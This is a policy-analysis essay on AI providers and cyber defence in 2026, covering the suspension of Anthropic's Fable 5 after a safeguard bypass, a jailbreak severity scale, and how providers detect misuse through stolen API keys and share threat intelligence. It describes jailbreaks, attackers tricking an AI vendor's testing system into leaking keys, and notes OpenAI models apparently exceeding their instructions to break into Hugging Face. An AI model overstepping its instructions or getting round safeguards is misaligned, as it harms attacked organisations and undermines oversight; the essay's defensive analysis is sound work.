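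In late August OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter on cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter asked frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents. The version on OpenAI's website, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks more loosely for "responsible model access", along with funding, training and hands-on support, especially for critical infrastructure operators that lack resources. It also asks the companies to invest in private disclosure and verified fixes.

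This was the right request to make six weeks after providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's responders. But the letter sets no deadlines or amounts, and a promise of emergency help does little good if a victim has to find the right form during an attack. Providers could arrange in advance for national response teams to vouch for victims who need temporary access.

*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) makes the wider case for defender access. The article discloses that Ondrejka's company, which sells military planning software, would benefit from rules granting that access. It also concedes that verified access can be stolen or misused, so emergency access should expire when the incident ends.

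### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a Mythos-class model. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released one to the public, Claude Fable 5. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

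Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic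 couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The late additions to the Glasswing list had also damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

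David Sacks, who advises the administration, said it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks said Anthropic had itself called for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way of unlocking the model as minor. An administration official told Axios that models at Mythos's level needed to go through the government until the government's own systems were secure enough, and that no rival's model had reached that level.

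Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the seriousness of the finding, saying that other public models could find the same simple flaws. It also said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

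Two days later security leaders published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it, and nearly 150 people eventually signed. They argued that defenders need models that can recognise insecure code. They also argued that Mythos-class models were good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They wanted any regulation to rest on scientific tests and to give companies time to fix problems. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to assess Amazon's report, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

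Others doubted that the order was legal. An expert cited by Dawn said the Commerce Department was using, for the first time, a power over emerging technologies from a 2018 law. Export rules generally don't cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, found the open letter's statements contradictory and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. His criticism has some merit, because if the models weren't special, defenders lost little when they went offline.

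The government had better grounds for a short pause than the letter acknowledged. Anthropic had changed its mind about safeguards within three weeks, a major partner had got past them within days, and there was no agreed way to judge how serious that was. Anthropic also mentioned only the discovery of flaws at first, and later added that the model had written one demonstration exploit.

The order was badly matched to the problem. The bypass affected Fable 5's safeguards, yet vetted defenders also lost Mythos 5. The worry about Chinese access helps explain why officials included Mythos 5, but they could have dealt with that by removing suspect organisations, as they had done once before. The order also restricted access by nationality, which does nothing to stop American criminals.

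On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 American institutions regained access, the Washington Examiner reports. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained in response to Amazon's report.

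In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the danger in June was probably smaller than the directive implied.

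Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the directive before Congress in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed it and said no such review was required. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

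Executive Order 14409, issued ten days before the directive, offered a more orderly process. Developers may voluntarily give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process. A process that officials enforce this way isn't really voluntary, and it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

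### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
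| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, then may raise it, for instance if no fix is foreseeable, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

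Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when it was new, would have been more severe than the same jailbreak today, which would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's discovery unlocked, so it would also score at or near zero. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, provided that someone other than Anthropic did the scoring, because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in the result.

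The scale has the same gap as the providers' capability thresholds, which didn't cover this autumn's low-effort attacks. A jailbreak that made a hosted model usable for such attacks could score zero on capability gain and be excluded, however many people used it. Anthropic counts a significant speed-up for experts as a gain, and it could also count making attacks faster or cheaper for anyone.

The scale also doesn't specify when to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. That is sensible, but the provider should also decide beforehand when it will switch off one capability, when it will withdraw the public model, and how vetted defenders will keep working in the meantime. Disabling exploit-writing for a week would be better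 than withdrawing a whole model for two and a half weeks.

### Delays before release

On 7 August, OpenAI delayed the launch of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that it had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Three days later, it gave vetted customers access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. The Next Web explains that the two decisions were consistent because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level below Critical.

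OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology reported that it had in fact reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore ended the delay by setting tighter limits for ordinary customers and keeping the riskier uses for approved ones, not by showing that Astra was less dangerous than the company had feared. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable if the company uses it to build and test such limits, and it disrupts customers much less than withdrawing a model they have come to depend on.

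Anthropic continued its own split release that month. It made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

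The pause returns Anthropic to the position it took in April and gave up in June, and after this autumn's attacks it is easy to defend. Customers keep the models they already have. But if vetted partners keep receiving new models while everyone else waits, the gap between large and small defenders will widen. Anthropic could narrow it by using its newest models to scan and help repair the software that small organisations depend on. It should also say what error rates its filters must reach before the pause ends, because in the spring it launched a model publicly 18 days after finding no safeguards adequate.

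## Detecting misuse and acting on it

Attackers have been using models already on sale, and pausing new releases does not prevent that. A provider therefore has to catch this misuse while it is happening. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic caught people using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for cyberattacks, and found no such use of Fable or the Mythos class.

Suppose a furniture retailer pays for a hosted model to answer its customers' emails, and somebody using the retailer's account directs the model to try stolen passwords on a hospital's server. The provider needs to notice the attack, find out who is responsible and stop it, preferably before the hospital loses any patient records.

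### Flags and linked accounts

An investigation usually starts with an automated flag. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen AI access, describes two kinds of monitoring on the company's Azure OpenAI Service. Classifiers scan prompts and answers for harmful content, and other software tracks each customer's pattern of use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Some investigations start with reports from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company combines automated detection with user reports.

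A provider can flag an account on little evidence because a flag should only lead to a closer look, and missing an attack does far more harm than a false flag. But attackers are rare enough that most flagged accounts will probably belong to honest customers, so the provider needs a second automated check to decide which accounts a person should review first.

A single conversation often isn't enough to detect misuse. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question is ordinary, but together they might point to an attack.

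Investigators also have to link accounts that the same person controls, which they can do by comparing payment details, connection addresses, targets and instructions. A shared address is weak evidence, since a whole university may use one, and a provider that bans accounts on that basis will punish people who have nothing to do with the attack. Two accounts that use the same unusual instructions to target the same hospital very probably belong to one attacker. If the provider bans only one of them, the attacker learns that the provider is watching and continues with the other account.

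### Investigation and intent

Next, a person has to review what happened, which exposes the customer's conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company lets only a small group of approved reviewers read conversations with its most capable models, typically after an automated flag, and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

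The reviewer should separate an attacker's actions from the attacker's claims. One extortion group in Anthropic's September report claimed it could remotely control electric-vehicle chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim. The commands a model issued and the replies it received are much better evidence of what an attacker did.

In the retailer's case, an employee may be attacking the hospital, a thief may have the retailer's credentials, or the hospital may have ordered a security test. The model may also have gone beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. A furniture company is unlikely to be testing a hospital's security. If the company's usual email traffic continues from its usual servers while the attack comes from somewhere else, stolen credentials are the best explanation.

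*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score that Anthropic used on 832 banned accounts. The score adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact, so someone with no bad intent can score highly. A provider can use the score to decide whom to investigate first, but shouldn't ban anyone on the score alone.

A reviewer should have evidence of a harmful act, and evidence tying the account holder to it, before concluding that the account holder meant harm. Copying patient records and drafting a ransom note would be enough to show a harmful act. An unexplained port scan (a check of which services a server offers) would not, and the reviewer should ask the customer about it. A tester wrongly judged to be an attacker can lose a contract, while clearing a real attacker leaves them with a working account and a better idea of which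 explanations the provider accepts.

### When the account holder is also a victim

An API key works for anyone who copies it. Customers accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, where criminals search for them. Anthropic says that a thief can resell a stolen key, or use it to run their own work at someone else's expense and make the activity look like the owner's.

A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, worked for a month this spring using only stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine that looked up members of a political movement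 by name.

This attacker rotated between keys so that the activity blended in with the key owners' traffic. A provider that examined each account separately might have seen only a slight increase in use. Comparing activity across accounts gives the provider a better chance of detecting the attacker, because the targets and methods stay the same when the key changes.

GTG-50020, the group that tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model, had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial technology companies. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several providers' models. The group used those keys to keep attacking the vendor while also attacking others. A provider that checked only the account name would have attributed these attacks to the vendor, which was one of the victims.

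Buyers of cheap access can also be victims. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Some of these buyers presumably found the discount suspicious, but a provider should still secure their accounts first and ask about the purchase afterwards, because whoever bought their credentials is probably responsible for any misuse that follows.

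### What a provider owes customers whose keys are stolen

The provider should disable the stolen key quickly and leave the rest of the account working. Banning the furniture retailer would stop the attack on the hospital, but it would also shut down the retailer's customer service and treat a victim as a criminal. The provider should also check whether the thief has created more keys, since the thief could use those to continue the attack.

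When a customer's key is stolen, the provider should call a contact it had on file before the theft, because the thief may be reading the account's email. It should tell the customer when the misuse began, which IP addresses it came from and what the key could reach. It should also tell the customer to clean the infected computer before making a new key. Anthropic describes thieves whose software stayed on victims' computers and sent them each new login after the old one stopped working.

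It is harder to decide who should pay for use of stolen keys. The customer agreement quoted in Microsoft's complaint makes the customer responsible for "any use of the Products" that breaks its terms. Microsoft sued the thieves, but a provider could read such a clause as making the customer pay for a thief's use. A fairer rule would cancel charges that clearly came from theft, unless the customer ignored a warning. Cancelling them in every case would give customers little reason to protect their keys, but a provider that can see a sudden change in use and does nothing shouldn't profit from it.

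Providers can also make stealing API keys less useful. Anthropic already requires Red Team customers to turn off API keys in its developer console, and from 15 December it will require the same of Defense Access customers. It recommends a system that identifies a customer's programs without a long-lived key. Ordinary customers could also benefit from this approach, from spending limits, and from a service that searches public code for exposed keys before criminals find them.

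### Cutting access or watching a little longer

Cutting off the attacker's access at once protects the hospital, but it may leave other victims undiscovered. If the attacker is working through a list of forty organisations and the provider has seen three of them, another day of watching could reveal more. Once cut off, the attacker may also move to a service that nobody is monitoring.

But the attacker is using the provider's own model to carry out the attack, and knowingly letting this continue increases the provider's legal risk. Attacks also move too fast for the provider to wait long before acting. In one of Anthropic's cases, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

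The provider should cut access at once if the model is inside somebody's system, is taking data, or could damage something. While an attacker is still choosing targets, the provider can defensibly delay the cutoff to keep watching, if it blocks harmful answers and warns each target it identifies. It should limit the delay to hours and have somebody outside the investigation approve it, since investigators will nearly always want to learn more.

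In most cases, searching stored records is a better way to find victims than leaving the attacker's account open to monitor it. A provider that has kept the last month's activity can close the account, then search the logs for every organisation the model contacted.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its possible responses. A provider can also limit its action to a single answer or API key, and milder measures need less evidence.

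| Action | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | The answer itself would be dangerous | A defender loses some time |
| Warn the customer | Repeated doubtful requests, with no victim in sight | An attacker learns to be careful |
| Disable one key | Use that doesn't fit the owner's normal work | The owner's program stops until someone replaces the key |
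| Restrict security work | Serious suspicion that the customer can't explain | A tester may miss a deadline or lose a client |
| Ban the account holder | A reviewer finds deliberate harm by that person | An honest customer loses the service entirely |

### Preserving evidence and warning victims

Anthropic deletes conversations with its most capable models after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Under such a rule, unflagged records from the first day of a month-long campaign like GTG-50029's would be due for deletion just as the campaign ended. An investigator should therefore put a hold on the records of every linked account as soon as the link seems likely. A mistaken hold somewhat reduces an innocent customer's privacy, but losing the records can leave victims unidentified and the police without a case.

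An attacker's conversations may contain stolen data, which in GTG-50029's case included student applications from minors. The provider should delete that data once investigators and victims no longer need it.

The provider should warn a victim as soon as it has good evidence that its model has entered, or is seriously trying to enter, a system the customer probably has no right to access. It doesn't need to be certain, since a mistaken warning does little harm. The warning should include the time, the addresses the attacker used, what the attacker appears to have taken and any access the attacker might still have.

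In the GTG-50029 case, up to 28 of the 42 targets may still have been secure when Anthropic identified them, and a quick warning would have helped those organisations more than any later report. Software suppliers need particular care. One of the extortionists in the September report broke into a supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In such a case, the model provider should tell the supplier first, and contact the customers itself if the supplier doesn't.

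Anthropic says it contacted victims in the extortion cases. In its general summary of the cyber cases, it says more vaguely that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A commitment to warn identifiable victims within a day would be better, with exceptions only for a police request or a danger to someone's safety.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

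Microsoft sued people who stole and resold access to its AI services. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the company discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to produce prohibited images, and that its investigation found thieves had collected the keys from public websites. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* adds that some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

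Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who mostly made sexual images of celebrities. The case is still relevant to cyberattacks because resellers can sell the same stolen access for any purpose. According to teiss, the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

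Microsoft revoked the stolen access, and in December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people under laws on hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. A court let it seize a website central to the operation. When the court unsealed the filings in January, members of the group began blaming one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. People on the group's channels also published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

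The case shows that an investigation can continue after the provider cuts access. Microsoft learned several names because it acted publicly and then kept monitoring the response. Its claim that the members' reaction is evidence of a powerful deterrent is less convincing, because frightened resellers may choose new aliases. A civil judgment will also be hard to enforce in Iran.

Microsoft's complaint distinguishes between gaining unlawful access and using it to make content that breaks Microsoft's rules. Three of the newly discovered users had gained unlawful access but apparently hadn't made any such content. An AI provider should draw the same distinction, because buying stolen access is wrong but doesn't prove that the buyer was attacking anyone.

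### Data retention

A provider can't link a customer's sessions if it deletes each one immediately. Some business customers had negotiated that arrangement, called zero data retention. On 9 June Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Mythos-class models. It pointed out that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests.

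Anthropic's tier programme for security professionals requires retention for the same reason, and by default it also requires human review of automated flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos are exempt here too, but only for their internal work, so a testing firm can't rely on the exemption when working for clients.

Those firms have good reason to object. *How is my data protected during and after penetration testing*, from the security consultancy Secure Ideas, promises to destroy scan results and other client data shortly after the firm finishes a report, or sooner if the client asks. The firm can't honestly promise this for a copy that an AI provider will hold for 30 days.

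Other customers objected too. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. In August Anthropic still called data retention essential, but admitted that requiring it would be unpopular and might hurt its business if competitors didn't do the same.

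OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, which keeps a customer's content on infrastructure that the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across it. On 1 September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. The public beta came in late November. Competition evidently influenced Anthropic's decision to give up a safeguard it had just called essential, which left it without that safeguard for these customers for nearly three months, in the same autumn that attacks rose. Filters on individual requests remained in place, and there is no evidence that attackers exploited the gap.

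Anthropic's new system stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software examines a rolling window of these conversations. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" without prompts or answers for the customer's security team (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

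Alerting the customer works well for stolen keys and disobedient agents, because the customer wants to stop them and knows best what normal use looks like. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, or if a dishonest employee handles the alerts. The provider also can't warn a hospital whose name it never sees. A thief like GTG-50029, who spreads work over several companies' keys, would leave each company with only part of the evidence.

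OpenAI handles the dishonest customer better. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the category and severity of each alert, but no content, and can use them to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share evidence if it wants to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't then check whether the system worked as described. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper, though an independent audit would be more convincing.

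When a risk is severe, OpenAI may keep and read a customer's flagged content, but only after notifying that customer in writing. The notice protects honest customers from secret surveillance, but it would also give a guilty one time to leave. A sensible compromise would let the provider suspend the account after a severe alert and restore it once the customer had shown an independent reviewer what happened. Customers who store their own data should also have to warn any outside victims they learn of through their alerts.

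### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

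Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold from the 1,700 reported for late 2025. The company may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or its detection may have become less accurate as it banned more people. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many security professionals lost access.

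The 42,000 is probably an undercount of wrongful bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is likely to be much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and many banned accounts presumably belong to spammers who open a new account instead of appealing.

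Anthropic says a user can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. It promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. That may be acceptable for a casual user, but a penetration tester in the middle of a contract, or a company whose key a thief misused, needs an answer within a day or two from someone who didn't make the original decision. The provider should say roughly what the account did wrong so that the user can respond. Publishing appeal figures by type of violation would show whether the provider's cyber bans are more or less reliable than its other bans.

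### When banned attackers come back

A ban closes an account, but the person can open another, buy a stolen key or switch to an open-weight model. Attackers like GTG-50029 lose almost nothing when a provider revokes one stolen key.

Taking down the infrastructure that supplies accounts does more than banning individual accounts. In December 2023 Microsoft seized websites belonging to Storm-1152, a group whose business depended on abusive sign-ups for Microsoft accounts, and sign-up traffic fell by about 60%. But the group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit the following July. Takedowns of Cobalt Strike servers also brought real but temporary gains. A provider should expect a ban only to delay attackers, but the delay still helps if, for example, a hospital uses it to change its passwords.

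The provider can make the next attempt harder by turning what it learned from a misuse case into new detection rules, as Anthropic says it did after its September cases. One case can justify a new rule for flagging accounts, but automatic blocking needs more evidence. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used publicly available penetration-testing frameworks, so blocking everyone who uses them would mainly stop honest testers. Before enforcing a rule, the provider should run it on past traffic from trusted customers and count how many it would have blocked.

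## Sharing threat intelligence with other companies, victims and governments

An attacker who loses access to one provider's model can move to a rival whose staff have never seen that person's servers, targets or habits. The rival then has to detect the attacker from scratch, and other organisations may suffer in the meantime. Providers can shorten that delay by sharing threat intelligence, which is information that helps someone recognise or stop an attacker. They collect a lot of it in their logs.

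### What is worth sharing

The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

| Information | Who can use it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise, such as a server address | Victims, network defenders, cloud hosts | Hours to weeks for blocking, longer for searching old logs |
| Account traces, such as payment details | Other AI providers | Until the attacker gets a new account, often days |
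| Attacker methods, such as distinctive instructions | Providers, security companies, response teams | Months or years |
| Jailbreaks | Providers whose models have the same weakness | Until each provider fixes it |
| Capability warnings, such as notice that a new model can defeat a common defence | Governments, software makers, infrastructure operators | Most useful before release |

IP addresses lose value quickly because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking each one causes an attacker, in what he called the "Pyramid of Pain". Addresses are near the bottom and the attacker's methods are at the top. Consistent with this ranking, the hacktivist GTG-50029 rotated stolen keys for a month but kept the same methods.

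An old address can still help a defender who has kept records. The FBI published its 102 addresses on 5 December, about two months after the earliest campaigns it described. Attackers had probably abandoned some of them by then, but a town hall could search its October logs for them. The sender should say when attackers used each address, because the hosting company may have since rented it to somebody harmless.

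### What each recipient needs

Suppose the thief who used a furniture retailer's key to attack a hospital worked from a rented cloud server and, after the model provider disabled the key, opened an account with a rival provider.

The rival needs the server address, any payment traces and the thief's distinctive instructions. Knowing the target would also help, because the thief may go back to the same hospital. But the hospital may still be vulnerable, so the provider should ask the hospital before naming it to anyone else. The rival doesn't need the retailer's name and might wrongly block the retailer if it knew.

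The cloud host needs the server's IP address, the exact time and a short description of the abuse. Hosts reassign addresses, so a report without a time could lead to the wrong customer. The host doesn't need to read the thief's prompts to shut down the server and preserve its disk, which may contain patient records or evidence of other break-ins.

The hospital needs the fullest account and needs it first. A national response team mainly needs details that would help it find other victims, such as the product the thief exploited and the number of organisations the model contacted. The police need to know what records the provider holds so they can request them through the courts before the provider deletes them.

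One provider often can't assemble all of this alone, because some attackers, such as the extortion group GTG-50020, use several companies' models.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between rival providers is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three categories of information:

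- vulnerabilities in frontier models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, with details of possible attackers and indicators
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons

The second category covers only threats *to* AI models. The thief with the retailer's key probably qualifies because the thief gained unauthorised access. A criminal who pays for an account and uses ordinary prompts to attack a hospital fits less well, unless the case also reveals a jailbreak or a worrying new capability. Low-effort attacks on old flaws caused much of this autumn's harm, and many of them could fall outside all three categories.

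The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including better threat detection, model evaluations and planning for incidents. These limits should reassure a company that fears a rival will use its disclosures to build a better product. But the list doesn't mention warning an outside victim, so a member that learns through the Forum of an attack on a hospital may be unsure whether it can warn the hospital. The Forum should add that use to the list.

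The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. It describes legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology.

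The report doesn't include the protocols themselves, and it gives no figures for how much members shared, how quickly, or how many attacks the sharing helped stop. In May the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gave no example. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or a few supply most of the information. The Forum could publish the number of items shared in each category and the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and neither figure would help an attacker.

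The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and later to build channels with governments. In May it described this expansion as still in progress. Who joins matters because attackers can choose any provider. Companies that rent out open-weight models on their own servers would be especially useful members, since they can see misuse that the models' makers can't.

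### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May brief that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and all sides contribute. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, normally because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

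In the hospital case, the provider shares information when it describes the thief's methods to a rival company. It reports an incident if the attack is serious enough that the law requires a report. It takes part in the response when it disables the key and helps the hospital find out what the thief accessed. The Forum points out that receiving a report does not give an authority the staff to help the hospital.

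The Forum wants governments to avoid rules that give companies a duty to report just because they take part in a sharing group. This makes sense for near misses and suspicious signs, because companies would otherwise stop mentioning them. But a company should still have to report any incident serious enough to meet the legal threshold, whether or not it has told the Forum.

The brief also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. A short first notice followed by a fuller report solves most of that problem. The Forum's preference for narrow definitions is partly self-interested, because its members would have to comply with the rules. But regulators do have trouble finding serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

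### Sharing centres and the 2015 Act

Other industries have shared threat intelligence for decades. In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A bank or hospital typically sends its centre an account of an attack, and the centre removes the victim's name before sharing the account with its other members. Health-ISAC, which joined Microsoft's lawsuit over Cobalt Strike, does this for healthcare.

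These centres would be useful to an AI provider because they already know whom to call. A provider that sees an attacker working through a list of clinics probably doesn't have the right contact at each one. The centres can't reach everyone, though, and small organisations may lack the staff to act on a warning. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. The pilot described in the article involves the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, and will use OpenAI's technology to help them find and prioritise weaknesses. Federal support for the Multi-State ISAC has changed.

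The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies legal protection, including from antitrust claims, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and it expires again on 11 December.

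*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. The renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, will support a long extension only if it comes with limits on government pressure over online speech. A change in the committee's leadership could break the deadlock in 2027, but the Act is due to expire before then.

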